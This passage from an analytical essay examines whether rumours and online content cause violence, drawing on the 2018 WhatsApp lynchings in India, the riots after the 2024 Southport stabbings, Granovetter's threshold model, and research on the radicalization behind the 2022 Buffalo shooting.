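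Prejudice helps to explain who died, though more clearly in the cow killings than in the kidnapping cases. In the Centre for Internet and Society's *Death by Social Media*, the sociologist T.K. Oommen says that crowds invariably attack people who already have a bad reputation. By IndiaSpend's count, Muslims made up 88 percent of those killed in cow-related violence, while those killed over kidnapping rumours were 14 Hindus, 3 Muslims and 16 people whose religion the newspapers did not report.

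Some victims were strangers whom nobody nearby could vouch for, rather than members of a despised group. The two men killed in Assam in June 2018 were a businessman and a musician from the state's largest city, who had apparently stopped to ask for directions. Alt News reports that villagers near Prayagraj, in Uttar Pradesh, chased health workers who had come to spray a dengue patient's home.

Prejudice also doesn't explain the timing well. Contempt for nomads predated 2018, as did stories about child-stealers in some regions. But Scroll.in reports that attacks also broke out in parts of western and southern India where local folklore seems to have no child-lifter figure. The rumour most likely set off the violence, while prejudice and unfamiliarity determined who was attacked.

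In *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui tested corrections of rumours in Uttar Pradesh, India, and Punjab, Pakistan. People who received corrections supported vigilantism less and were more in favour of holding vigilantes accountable. This supports the view that factual beliefs matter, because correcting rumours should have made little difference if they were only an excuse for prejudice. However, the experiment measured attitudes rather than violence, and the police corrections in Dhule did not prevent the killing of the five men.

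Whether an attack became a killing often depended on who else was there. On the evening of the Rainpada killings, another crowd attacked a couple, their toddler and two relatives in Malegaon, in the neighbouring district. MPR News' *Fake news turns deadly in India* (2018) reports that a resident pulled them behind his gate while the crowd broke his windows with stones, and that all five survived. In Telangana that May, a villager called the police and saved a man whom a crowd was beating, according to Scroll.in. Gangurde tried both sheltering the victims and calling the police but failed, perhaps because the police were too far away and the crowd kept growing.

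The threat of punishment was a weak deterrent, and punishment came slowly. The Assam court convicted 20 people and acquitted 25 in April 2026, nearly eight years after the killings, and NDTV reports that all 20 received life sentences. The court found that a crowd of 150 to 200 had gathered and that at least 50 had taken part. Many of those present may therefore only have watched.

### What WhatsApp's forwarding limits did

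Within weeks of the Rainpada killings, WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages. It then limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once and removed the quick-forward button for videos and photos. Users could still forward the same message again to more chats, and each chat could be a group. The limit therefore slowed rumours without blocking them, and it did not affect those spread by word of mouth or television.

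WhatsApp later extended the limit to other countries and said that forwarding had fallen by 25 percent worldwide. In 2019, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the spread of messages through public groups and found that such limits could cause long delays but would not stop highly viral content. A delay could still save lives if it gave the police or fact-checkers time to respond, but neither WhatsApp's figure nor the simulation measured the effect on attacks.

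The attack counts allow only a crude comparison. IndiaSpend recorded 61 attacks in 2018 up to 6 July, or about ten a month. Subtracting IndiaSpend's figures from the later totals leaves 37 further attacks by Gaon Connection's count and 17 by Scroll.in's. If both totals run to about August 2019, the later rate was between one and three attacks a month.

This apparently large fall is poor evidence that the limits worked. WhatsApp introduced them when attacks were at their peak, with nine in the first six days of July, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Police were also making arrests and running their own campaigns, and newspapers may have reported fewer of the attacks that killed nobody. The limits applied to the whole country, so no unaffected districts could serve as V₀. Researchers could instead compare districts with many and few WhatsApp users before and after the change,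 as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did for Germany's law on hateful posts.

The rumour kept spreading after the limits. In late November 2018, BOOM reported that stories about organ theft were going viral again, with the same photograph of Syrian children. Later, crowds in Patna, the capital of Bihar, carried out five attacks and killed three people. Scroll.in notes that Bihar had previously recorded only one such attack, in 2012, and that police said no child had gone missing in the areas where the new attacks took place.

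## False claims about the Southport attacker and the 2024 riots in England

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife killed three girls and injured ten other people at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Over the following week, crowds across the country attacked mosques, police officers and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Many commentators blamed a false claim that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Unlike the rumours in India, which described crimes that hadn't happened, this claim was about who had committed a real crime. The murders could have led to some of the violence on their own, so it is harder to tell how much the false claim caused.

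### From the stabbings to the last riot

News outlets could not name the suspect because he was under 18. An invented name, "Ali Al-Shakati", soon spread online, along with claims that he was Muslim or Syrian, or had recently arrived on a small boat. Full Fact's *What role did misinformation play in riots after the Southport stabbings?* (2024) identifies Channel 3 Now, which presented itself as a news outlet, as one of the first accounts to post the name on X. The account had fewer than 3,300 followers, but others with far larger audiences made similar claims. The influencer Andrew Tate blamed an "illegal migrant" in a post that got 15.2 million views, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* (2025).

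Merseyside Police said the suspect was born in Cardiff, and later said the name was wrong. A riot broke out in Southport on the evening of 30 July, after a vigil for the victims. On 1 August a judge let the media name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, partly because secrecy allowed people "to continue to spread misinformation in a vacuum".

Drury, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the 2024 Summer Riots in the UK*, put the total at about 29 disorders in 27 towns and cities over seven days. They list most of them by date:

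| Date | Places | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 30 July | Southport | 1 |
| Wednesday 31 July | London, Manchester, Hartlepool, Aldershot | 4 |
| Thursday 1 August | None listed | 0 |
| Friday 2 August | Sunderland, Liverpool | 2 |
| Saturday 3 August | Leeds, Manchester, Nottingham, Liverpool, Stoke-on-Trent, Blackpool, Bristol, Hull, Belfast | 9 |
| Sunday 4 August | Rotherham, Bolton, Middlesbrough, Tamworth, Solihull, Hull, Weymouth, Sheffield | 8 |
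| Monday 5 August | Plymouth, Belfast, Darlington | 3 |

Of these 27 disorders, 22 took place after the judge's decision, and 17 at the weekend, when most people are free. On Wednesday 7 August, opponents of the riots held dozens of counter-demonstrations, and the riots ended. More than 300 police officers had been injured, and by the end of October the police had made 1,590 arrests.

### Hanley, Tamworth and Bristol

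Drury and colleagues reconstructed the riots in Bristol, Tamworth and Hanley (the centre of Stoke-on-Trent) from videos, photographs, news reports, social media posts and interviews with police officers, counter-protesters and witnesses. They also had arrest data from Staffordshire Police. Where sources conflicted, they gave more weight to those with a definite time and place. They chose these places partly because they had contacts there, so the three riots are not a representative sample.

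| | Hanley, 3 August | Bristol, 3 August | Tamworth, 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigrant crowd at its largest | up to 400 | about 200 | about 250 |
| Opponents | 50–70 counter-protesters, and around 200 men defending a mosque | 600–700 counter-protesters | 10–15 counter-protesters |
| Main targets | two mosques | asylum hotel | asylum hotel |
| Duration | 7 hours | 5–6 hours | 6 hours |
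| People in the arrest data | 94 | no data | 72 |

The violence was worst in Tamworth. At 19:26, between 100 and 130 people, some masked, surged towards about 30 police officers outside the Holiday Inn Express. Over the next two hours, rioters broke open a fire door, threw in a petrol bomb and set a police officer alight, while staff moved the asylum seekers staying there to higher floors. None of the asylum seekers or staff were injured.

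Organizers had advertised all three events as protests, but Drury and colleagues conclude that they were mostly collective attacks. The researchers found no evidence that peaceful crowds had turned violent after police treated everyone in them as a threat, as had happened in some earlier riots. About half of each crowd took part in the disorder. Many of the others cheered, and nobody seems to have openly objected.

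The crowds were white and mostly male. Far-right activists helped plan and promote the events in Hanley and Bristol but seem to have been a minority in all three crowds. Football fans whom the police considered likely to cause trouble were another significant minority, and some of them were also far-right activists. In Hanley, supporters of Stoke City and Port Vale suspended their feud to march together. About a fifth of those arrested in Hanley and Tamworth were under 18.

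Most of the others had no known affiliation. Drury and colleagues inferred their views from chants, flags, graffiti and reported conversations, which were consistently hostile to immigrants and Muslims. This evidence covers between 180 and 350 people out of roughly 850. The researchers could not interview any rioters because those they might have approached were hostile to academics. They therefore don't know how many people came because of their views on immigration, or whether the rioters thought the public was on their side.

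The choice of targets is good evidence that hostility to Muslims and asylum seekers guided the crowds, but weaker evidence that the claim about the Southport attacker did. The Home Office had housed asylum seekers in the Tamworth hotel since 2022, and residents, businesses and the local MP had campaigned against it. About a month before the riot, false stories that asylum seekers from the hotel were harassing people had led to a Facebook group whose stated aim was to "get illegal migrants out of our town". The flyer for the event appeared in that group. The Southport murders may have determined when people attacked the hotel more than which building they chose.

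A second false claim had a much clearer effect. During a fight near a mosque in Hanley, one man from the anti-immigrant crowd was hit with a hammer and another was knocked down by a thrown object. Neither was seriously hurt, but people claimed in online videos that both had been stabbed and that one had died. At 13:45 this claim reached the main crowd outside the town hall, and they headed together to where the fight had been. Soon afterwards, 200 to 250 people advanced on a second mosque, where defenders drove them back with stones and fireworks. The siege lasted two or three hours.

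The crowd moved suddenly just after the false claim reached it, and no other event that afternoon explains the move. The claim probably caused much of the siege, but the people it reached had already tried to get to an asylum hotel and had thrown missiles at police. At 17:15 the police announced that nobody had been stabbed. Drury and colleagues think this helped stop more people from joining, though the crowd had already begun to shrink.

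### Ideology, curiosity and hatred of the police

The police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMICFRS) seems to contradict this account of the crowds. Its *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* attributes incitement mostly to disaffected individuals, influencers or groups, rather than extremists or criminal factions, and adds that "it was mainly unrelated to their ideology or political views". It is unclear whether this applies to the people who incited the violence or to those who took part. The inspectors interviewed more than 330 people across the police service and read over 700 documents. That evidence can establish what the police knew and did, but it is a poor guide to what the rioters were thinking.

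The inspectors also found no conclusive evidence that any one group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder, while Drury and colleagues describe a significant element of premeditation. Both findings can be right, since people can set out to attack a hotel without a national organization telling them to.

The best direct evidence on motives comes from interviews with children for the Children's Commissioner's report, *Children's involvement in the 2024 riots* (2025). Her office spoke to 14 of the 84 children whom prosecutors had charged by the end of October 2024. Many said they had come across a riot on their way home or on a bike ride, or had gone to see what was happening. Others wanted revenge on the police for earlier mistreatment, or free goods from looted shops. Several had seen posts advertising a "peaceful protest" but didn't know what it was about. None said they had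 acted out of hostility to immigrants, and none described seeing extremist posts.

The Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, concludes that misinformation and racism played a role but did not drive the children's actions. But the children may have had reasons to hide racist views. Sabby Dhalu of the campaign group Stand Up to Racism told The Independent that many may have been ashamed to admit them. Six of the 14 were in custody, and the interviewers did not check their accounts against their case files. However, some admitted to unflattering motives, and a couple said they would do it again but try harder not to get caught.

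Even if every child told the truth, the interviews provide little evidence about adults, who made up about 90 percent of those charged. Several children said the adults in the crowd were the ones with racist views, and that adults had handed them bricks to throw.

The interviews also can't rule out spillover. A boy who joined a riot because it looked fun could do so only because others had already started one. If the false claim brought those people out, it was a cause of his violence too, even if he never heard it. RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda seem to have had a similar effect on men who never listened to them.

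This also helps reconcile the children's accounts with the evidence from the three towns. The people who chose the target and set off for it may have had a clear ideology, while many of those who joined them did not.

### The case for a larger role

*When Lies Go Viral. Social Media and the 2024 UK Riots* gives online falsehoods a much larger role. It describes a feedback loop in which false claims led to violence, and people then posted footage of the violence as proof of the claims. Events in Hanley fit the second half of this loop well. The study draws on 40 news reports, official documents and other secondary sources, mostly from the two weeks after the stabbings. Because it excluded material with no connection to online activity, it can show how online falsehoods might have led to street violence, but it could not have found that they didn't matter.

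Its figures for exposure are also hard to interpret. It reports that the false claims had 155 million impressions on X, and that the invented name reached an estimated 1.7 billion users. The second figure can't be the number of people who saw the name on X, because each of them would have added at least one impression. That figure may come from adding up the followers of every account that posted the name.

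The crowds in the three towns averaged about 280 people. If the other crowds were similar, about 8,000 people attended the 29 disorders, and half of them took part in the violence. Tate's post alone had almost 2,000 views for every person in the crowds. As with the 5G rumour, nearly everyone who saw the claim stayed at home, but that doesn't explain why the others went out.

Other official bodies also gave online content a role. The inspectorate's full report says that it "served as a call to arms for large groups of disillusioned people" (quoted in Rowe, *Report on police response to summer riots*). A parliamentary committee found that a lack of official information had allowed disinformation to flourish (Jacques, 2025, *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder*). Neither finding includes an estimate of how many riots would have happened without the false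 claims. A call to arms can also mobilize people who never believed the story about the asylum seeker. The flyers that Drury and colleagues quote gave a time and place and mentioned boats and children, but didn't mention the attacker's identity.

There is even less evidence on AI-generated images. The Guardian reported at the time on one from an X account called Europe Invasion, which showed men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. The image had hundreds of thousands of views. The same account's written claim that the attacker was "a Muslim immigrant" had nearly 4 million, according to *When Lies Go Viral*. View counts can't show whether either post brought anyone onto the streets. Anyone could have written at least the false name and the story about the boat without AI.

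### Why the riots outlasted the correction

Most of the riots happened after the police and the court had corrected the false claims. Drury and colleagues mention this as a reason to doubt that misinformation explains the whole wave. That is fair, but the claims could still have caused the first riot, which could have led to the others.

Some people probably never saw the correction or assumed that the police were lying. For others, the correction may not have mattered. Rudakubana was born in Cardiff, but his parents came from Rwanda, and people who regard black Britons as foreigners could have taken his real name as confirmation. The grievance had also become more general. Facts about the attacker could not refute the complaint on the flyer for Tamworth that immigrants were "being put before the British public and our children".

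The riots also gave people new reasons to take part. In a blog post written that August, the University of Sussex's *The August 2024 riots* (2024), the explanation for the spread is what people believed about other people's beliefs. Someone who hates immigrants may do nothing about it for years because they expect to be alone, or to be arrested. According to the post, three things can change these expectations:

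- Large gatherings make people think that their views are widely shared. Three days before the Southport riot, thousands had marched in London in support of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson.
- News that the police have lost control in one town suggests that they won't cope in the next.
- Calls to gather, together with riots elsewhere over the same issue, make people expect that others nearby will come out too.

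A correction about the attacker does not change these expectations. The post proposes a theory without testing it, but some evidence fits. Many rioters in the three towns did not hide their faces, which could mean they expected public support, although Drury and colleagues note that they may also have been reckless. One child told the Commissioner's office that "if everyone else is doing it, it must be alright".

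### How one person can decide whether there is a riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on such expectations. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

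If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window. But nobody now has a threshold of 1, and the next most willing people need to see two rioters before they join, so the riot ends with one person.

More generally, if r people are rioting, the number at the next step is the number of people whose threshold is r or less:

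| People already rioting | Willing to riot, first crowd | Willing to riot, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (stops here) |
| 2 | 3 | not reached |
| 99 | 100 | not reached |

The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference no survey could detect. Yet a reporter would describe the first crowd as a violent mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a vandal.

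The model shows why a message's average effect on opinion can be a poor predictor of its effect on violence. Suppose a rumour affects only one person in the second crowd, one of the two with a threshold of 2, and lowers that threshold to 1. There are now 100 rioters instead of one, so the rumour accounts for 99 percent of the participation. If it had instead lowered someone's threshold from 60 to 59, there would still be only one rioter.

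People can also act on the number of rioters they expect instead of the number they see. Someone who would join a riot only after 30 others had joined may read that hundreds will gather outside a hotel and set off before anyone has arrived. If enough people do the same, the prediction comes true. This may explain how the flyers worked and why riots in some towns made riots in others more likely.

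The counter-demonstrations of 7 August could have discouraged further rioting by convincing potential rioters that few people would join them and many would oppose them. Drury and colleagues list this as an open question. The last disorders they list took place on 5 August, two days before the counter-demonstrations, so the wave may already have been ending. Courts were also handing out prison sentences by then, and the head of the inspectorate believes these deterred people.

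A weakness of Granovetter's model is that nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and after any riot we can say they must have been low enough. The model fits the children who joined because everyone else had done so, but it fits Tamworth less well. About half the crowd there surged forward at once, shortly after a group of younger men had arrived, which looks more like people who came ready to fight than individuals joining one by one.

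### The Liverpool parade crash

On 26 May 2025, a driver hit spectators at Liverpool football club's victory parade and injured dozens. Merseyside Police, which had also dealt with the Southport attack, quickly announced that the suspect was a 53-year-old white British man from the area. No riots followed, but that does not by itself show that the announcement prevented them.

The announcement did not prevent false claims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 55 posts on X with false or misleading claims about the driver, such as that he wasn't really white or that the police were covering something up. Within two days those posts had 29 million views, compared with 24.7 million for the posts the group examined from news outlets and official sources. If the announcement prevented a riot, it must have done so by persuading enough potential rioters, or by making them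 expect that others wouldn't turn out.

But the two cases differed in other ways. Three girls were murdered in Southport, while nobody died in Liverpool. By May 2025, people had also seen hundreds of rioters go to prison. And the contrast in openness is smaller than it appears, because the police quickly said in 2024 that the Southport suspect was born in Cardiff.

The most important difference is what the police had to announce. In Liverpool, the truth gave people hostile to immigrants nobody to attack, so there might have been no riot even if the police had said nothing for a week. With one case of each kind, we cannot separate the effect of a fast announcement from the effect of its content.

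Accurate information can also come before violence. In July 2025, crowds clashed with police outside an asylum hotel in Epping, near London, after prosecutors charged a resident with sexual assault. A court later convicted him. A proper test of quick announcements would compare many attacks where police released details about the suspect with many where they did not, including some where the suspect was an asylum seeker.

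## The Buffalo shooting and research on online radicalization

On 14 May 2022, an 18-year-old white man killed ten people, all of them Black, and wounded three more at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. Unlike the rioters in England, who set out expecting others to join them, he acted alone, without a crowd to urge him on or an organization to send him. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the online platforms he had used and concluded that October that they had radicalized him. If content can lead someone to murder with little help from anyone in person, this is a likely example.

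### From the forums to the attack

James's office reviewed thousands of pages of documents and posts from sites including 4chan, Reddit, Discord and YouTube, according to ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*. James found that the attacker "was first indoctrinated and radicalized through online platforms" (Axios, *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say*, 2022). *The Buffalo Attack* (Amarasingam, Argentino and Macklin, 2022) used the attacker's own writings to work out how this happened.

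By his account, he had lost touch with almost all his friends and spent much of his life online. On 4chan, an anonymous forum with almost no moderation, he came to believe in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants and people of colour. He despaired and considered suicide. He then watched a recording of the March 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques and broadcast the shooting live. The video and the gunman's manifesto convinced him that he could act himself, and he then read about earlier attackers in the United States, whom he admired. In November 2021 he began a diary of his preparations on a private chat server and added to it several times a day for six months.

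The forums seem to have mainly influenced the shooter's acceptance, and the Christchurch attack his justification and intention. But his intention wavered. He postponed the attack several times, wrote repeatedly in his diary that he did not want to go through with it, and said more than a dozen times that he could no longer turn back. Nobody else could read the diary at that point, so nobody was holding him to the plan. Amarasingam and colleagues think he felt obligated to the readers he expected to have after the attack.

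Nearly all of this comes from the attacker himself. He intended the diary to become public, and Amarasingam and colleagues treat it as propaganda as well as a record. He also had a reason to exaggerate his connection to a famous killer, because it gave him status among the people he wanted to impress. His statement at his sentencing in February 2023 was more sober: "I believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (ABC News, 2026). He is serving life without parole for state crimes, and a federal trial to decide whether he should be executed was due to open on 7 December 2026.

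An event in June 2021 complicates his story. Asked at school about his plans after graduation, he said he wanted to carry out a murder-suicide, according to Education Week (2022), which cites the FBI. Associated Press' *Authorities investigating Buffalo shooter's prior threats against school, mental health* (2022) cites an unnamed official who said, more specifically, that the shooter had threatened to carry out a shooting at the school around graduation. Buffalo's police commissioner said the threat was general and had nothing to do with race.

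The Buffalo shooter may have already absorbed the racist ideology and kept it to himself, or he may have first wanted to kill and die, then found a reason and a group of victims in the forums. Without 4chan and the Christchurch video, he very probably would not have driven 200 miles to shoot Black strangers, but it is much less certain that he would have shot nobody.

### Chances to stop him

After the remark at school, state police took him for a mental health evaluation at a hospital, which released him after a day and a half. New York law allowed the police to ask a court for an order temporarily barring him from owning or buying guns. The state police told City & State (2022) that they had not requested one, though they would not confirm that he was the student. He later bought his rifle from a licensed dealer, so an order still in force at the time would have blocked the sale.

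The police had no further contact with him. His diary contained videos and texts by earlier attackers that technology companies had already catalogued as terrorist material, but the platform did not detect them. About half an hour before the attack, he invited others to read the diary, and 15 accepted. To stop the attack, a warning from one of them would have had to reach the right police force within minutes.

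His doubts suggest that someone might have been able to talk him out of it earlier, but he had drifted away from most of the people who could have done so.

### The two pyramids

To judge how typical this path is, it helps to know how many people hold similar views and how many of them act. The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, divide the opinion and action pyramids into four levels each:

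| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence | Terrorist: breaks the law and targets civilians |
| Third | Justifier: thinks violence for the cause is right | Radical: breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Sympathizer: believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Activist: takes legal political action |
| Base | Neutral: does not care about the cause | Inert: does nothing for the cause |

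The two columns are independent, and people can skip levels in either. The Buffalo attacker seems to have gone from the bottom of the action pyramid to the top without a period of legal activism.

Some survey evidence supports keeping the levels apart. In earlier research, McCauley and Moskalenko asked people how willing they were to act legally for a group and how willing they were to act illegally or violently. The answers formed two distinct scales, which were related differently to people's past actions. Being very willing to march therefore does not simply put someone partway to being willing to attack.

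McCauley's claim that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act comes from comparing two rough numbers. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko calculate that this is about 50,000 adults in each country. They put the number of people involved in jihadist action at "perhaps hundreds" in each. If that number is 500, and all of them thought such bombing was justified, 1 percent of the people who held that view acted.

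Both numbers could be quite wrong. Surveys tend to overstate support for violence, as the dispute over American polls showed. If four-fifths of the apparent justifiers had misread the question or clicked carelessly, there would be 10,000 real ones, and 500 attackers would be 5 percent of them. A poll also captures opinion at one moment, while people have years to act. But some of those who acted had no radical ideas, which makes the true share of justifiers who acted lower. The calculation also covers only one ideology. It still supports the claim that nearly all justifiers never act, but not a figure as precise as 99 percent.

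Ideas can still matter even when few of the people who hold them act. If 50,000 justifiers are 5 percent of a population, the other 95 percent are 950,000 people. If only half of the 500 attackers were justifiers, then 250 of the 50,000 justifiers acted, and 250 of the 950,000 others, so the justifiers acted at 19 times the rate of everyone else. Even so, 99.5 percent of the justifiers did not act, and a policy aimed at everyone with radical opinions would almost entirely target people who will never attack anyone. McCauley and Moskalenko warn that such policies can also provoke a backlash.

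Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen's attitudes-behaviors corrective model describes the same gap between opinion and action, but replaces the pyramids with a graph. One axis is a person's sympathy for ideological violence and the other is their involvement in it. A person's history is a line on the graph, which can move back towards the origin as well as away from it. This fits the months of wavering in the Buffalo diary better than a set of levels does. The pyramids better show how many people are at each level at a given time. Both models reject the idea that opinion automatically leads to action, so the choice between them matters little for estimating how much violence persuasive content causes.

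### Recruitment by friends and relatives

McCauley and Moskalenko list several routes into extremist violence that don't require extreme ideas, including love, the appeal of risk and status, and a series of steps that each seem minor. A person who has lost a job, a partner or a home is more open to all of these because they have fewer ties to hold them back.

Much of the evidence concerns personal contact. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in violent jihad and found that friends and family were central to how they became involved. Some developed a radical ideology only after joining. Mohammed Hafez found that the great majority of foreign fighters in Iraq had travelled there in small groups. In Britain, Quintan Wiktorowicz found that people came to the radical group al-Muhajiroun through activists they already knew or had met at its study groups and demonstrations.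 These findings resemble what Rwandan prisoners told Scott Straus about being recruited face to face.

But Sageman studied only people who took part, so his work can't show how much having a friend in the movement raises the risk of taking part.

Fewer studies compare terrorists with peaceful people who share their cause. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King profiled 58 people involved in al-Qaeda-inspired terrorism and 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups had experienced some social exclusion and distrusted the government. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower understanding of Islam, while the radicals were more likely to have been to university, held a job and joined political protests. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that peer pressure and a code of honour that rewarded violence were often part of the path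 to violence. If ideology were the main cause, we would expect the terrorists to know it better. The samples are small, though, and the researchers interviewed most of the radicals but profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports.

Lone attackers are harder to explain this way, because nobody recruits them. McCauley and Moskalenko propose two types. People of the first type, disconnected-disordered, have a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems (especially depression) and experience with weapons. They resemble school shooters and assassins so closely that which label they get may depend only on how they describe their grievance. The Buffalo attacker fits this type well. He was isolated and suicidal, he practised with guns, and he had apparently talked about a murder-suicide at school.

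People of the second type, caring-compelled, are socially connected and feel unusual sympathy for those they see as victims. The example given is an American who shut down abortion clinics with anthrax threats. He acted after holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. He needed no propaganda at that moment, although his belief that abortion is murder must have come from somewhere.

The Buffalo attacker's lack of personal contact may also have mattered. Friends can draw a person into violence, but they can also notice a change in him and object to it. The attacker had an imagined audience instead of friends, and it only pushed him toward violence.

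### What the Campbell review measured

Individual cases can't show how strongly online content is linked to radicalization in general. The best summary of the evidence is Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd's *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (2022), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 4 experimental and 49 observational studies, from a search that ran to August 2020. The review uses the two-pyramids model to separate radicalization of opinion, which includes supporting violence or being willing to commit it, from radicalization of action, which requires actual involvement.

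The experiments randomly assigned people to see different material and then measured their views. Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 12 samples, totaling 3,196 people, and found a very small effect, with a Hedges' g of 0.08. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If we picked one person who had seen the supposedly radicalizing material and one who hadn't, the first would have the more radical views about 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the material had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.19, or from about 49 to 55 times out of 100, so the true effect could be zero.

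This is weaker evidence against an effect of propaganda than it seems, because most of the material wasn't propaganda. One experiment used clips from action films and footage of a protest, another used news stories, and a third used political messages with violent or neutral wording. Only one used a propaganda video, which was from the Islamic State group and lasted about six minutes. No experiment came close to the Buffalo attacker's months of daily immersion. For people with aggressive personalities, the combined effect was 0.13, and its interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.25).

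The observational studies asked people what they had seen and compared this with their views or actions. Wolfowicz and colleagues summarized the links as correlations:

| Exposure | Correlation with radical opinion | Correlation with radical action |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | too few studies |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

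Exposure to radical content is passive when people come across it and active when they seek it out or engage with it. General use of Facebook or Twitter had correlations below 0.1 with radical opinion, so the type of content matters much more than time spent online.

A correlation of 0.23 is small by one common interpretation. Squaring it gives 0.05, which means that exposure accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people in radical action. For active exposure the figure is 8 percent. But when an act is rare, a small correlation can go with a large difference in rates. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 have seen radical content and 30 have taken part in political violence. If 15 of those 30 had seen the content, the correlation would be 0.23. The rate of violence would then be nine times higher among the exposed (15 percent, compared with 1.7 percent among everyone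 else), although 85 of the 100 exposed people would have done nothing violent.

Compared with other known risk factors, exposure to radical content online is a fairly weak predictor of radical opinions but a relatively strong predictor of radical action. Most risk factors are more strongly linked to opinions than to behaviour. Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that a factor with the opposite pattern may help turn existing views into action, which would be mobilization rather than persuasion. That would match the evidence from Rwanda and Germany. However, the estimates for action combine only four studies of passive exposure and five of active exposure, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily with those for opinion.

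Exposure to radical content online is about as closely linked to political violence as social media use is to ordinary delinquency, where the correlation is about 0.21. Having delinquent friends or being exposed to violence offline is considerably more strongly linked to offending than most kinds of media are.

### Do extremists seek out the content?

These correlations would also appear if the content had no effect and extremists sought it out. Wolfowicz and colleagues could not establish whether exposure or extremism came first in 45 of the observational studies, because those studies questioned people only once. Only two followed the same people over time. Another two compared known violent extremists with other people, so exposure presumably came before the attack, but not necessarily before the intention to attack. Someone planning an attack has reason to look up earlier ones, and much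 of what the Buffalo attacker did online in the six months before the shooting was preparation.

A third factor could also produce both violence and exposure to radical content. Wolfowicz and colleagues discuss low self-control, one of the most important risk factors for radicalization. Some evidence suggests that people with low self-control also see more radical content, perhaps because they spend more time online. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with exposure and 0.5 with violence, those two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between exposure and violence. Correlations of 0.5 would be very strong for a single trait, but several traits with weaker correlations could together produce the same result.

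The correlations in the review do not control for such traits. In research on violent media and aggression, adding controls has reduced some estimates by as much as half. Halving the correlations here would leave about 0.12 and 0.14, which could still partly reflect reverse causation.

Another problem is that someone who cares about a cause is more likely to remember seeing content about it, which would make the link look stronger than it is. We also can't simply ask extremists what influenced them. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, who believed that the media had little effect on their own views but a large effect on other people's. The Buffalo attacker, by contrast, said the media had a large effect on his own views.

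People can both seek out extremist content and be changed by it, and each can reinforce the other. A lonely teenager with some racist views may visit a racist forum, become more racist, and then look for something more extreme. If so, removing the content would prevent some violence, but less than the raw correlation between viewing it and violence implies.

In a lawsuit, survivors and victims' families argue that recommendation algorithms played a large role in this process. They say the platforms were defective products that addicted the attacker and fed him racist and violent material. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a majority of the judges on New York's Appellate Division dismissed these claims because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judges accepted the families' account for the sake of argument and did not decide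 whether it was true. The case has since gone to the state's highest court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July 2026.

The attacker credited 4chan with his racist views. According to the ruling, the families acknowledged that 4chan doesn't use a recommendation algorithm. This fits the self-selection account, because no algorithm on the site chose the material for him, although an algorithm elsewhere may have led him there.

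### Copying earlier attackers

The Christchurch gunman had himself drawn on earlier killers, including one who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Amarasingam and colleagues list four more far-right attackers who struck in California, Texas, Norway and Germany within seven months of Christchurch and claimed it as an inspiration. The four killed 27 people. The researchers compare this chain of attacks to the "cultural script" that the sociologist Ralph Larkin identified among school shooters who referred to the 1999 Columbine massacre.

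The evidence that the Buffalo attacker copied the Christchurch gunman is very strong. James's office found that the attacker's manifesto overlapped with the gunman's by 63 percent, with 23 percent of it copied word for word, according to ASIS International. Amarasingam and colleagues put the overlap at 67 percent. Like the gunman, the attacker published his manifesto beforehand and broadcast the attack live. He originally planned it for the anniversary of the Christchurch shooting.

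It is harder to tell whether imitation increases the number of attacks or only changes their form. A man already set on mass murder might copy the most famous recent example, as Michael Whitty's fire in Kirkby followed others nearby. The Buffalo attacker claimed that the Christchurch shooting turned him from suicide to murder. This is direct evidence that imitation can cause additional attacks, but it comes from someone who wanted to be seen as the Christchurch gunman's successor.

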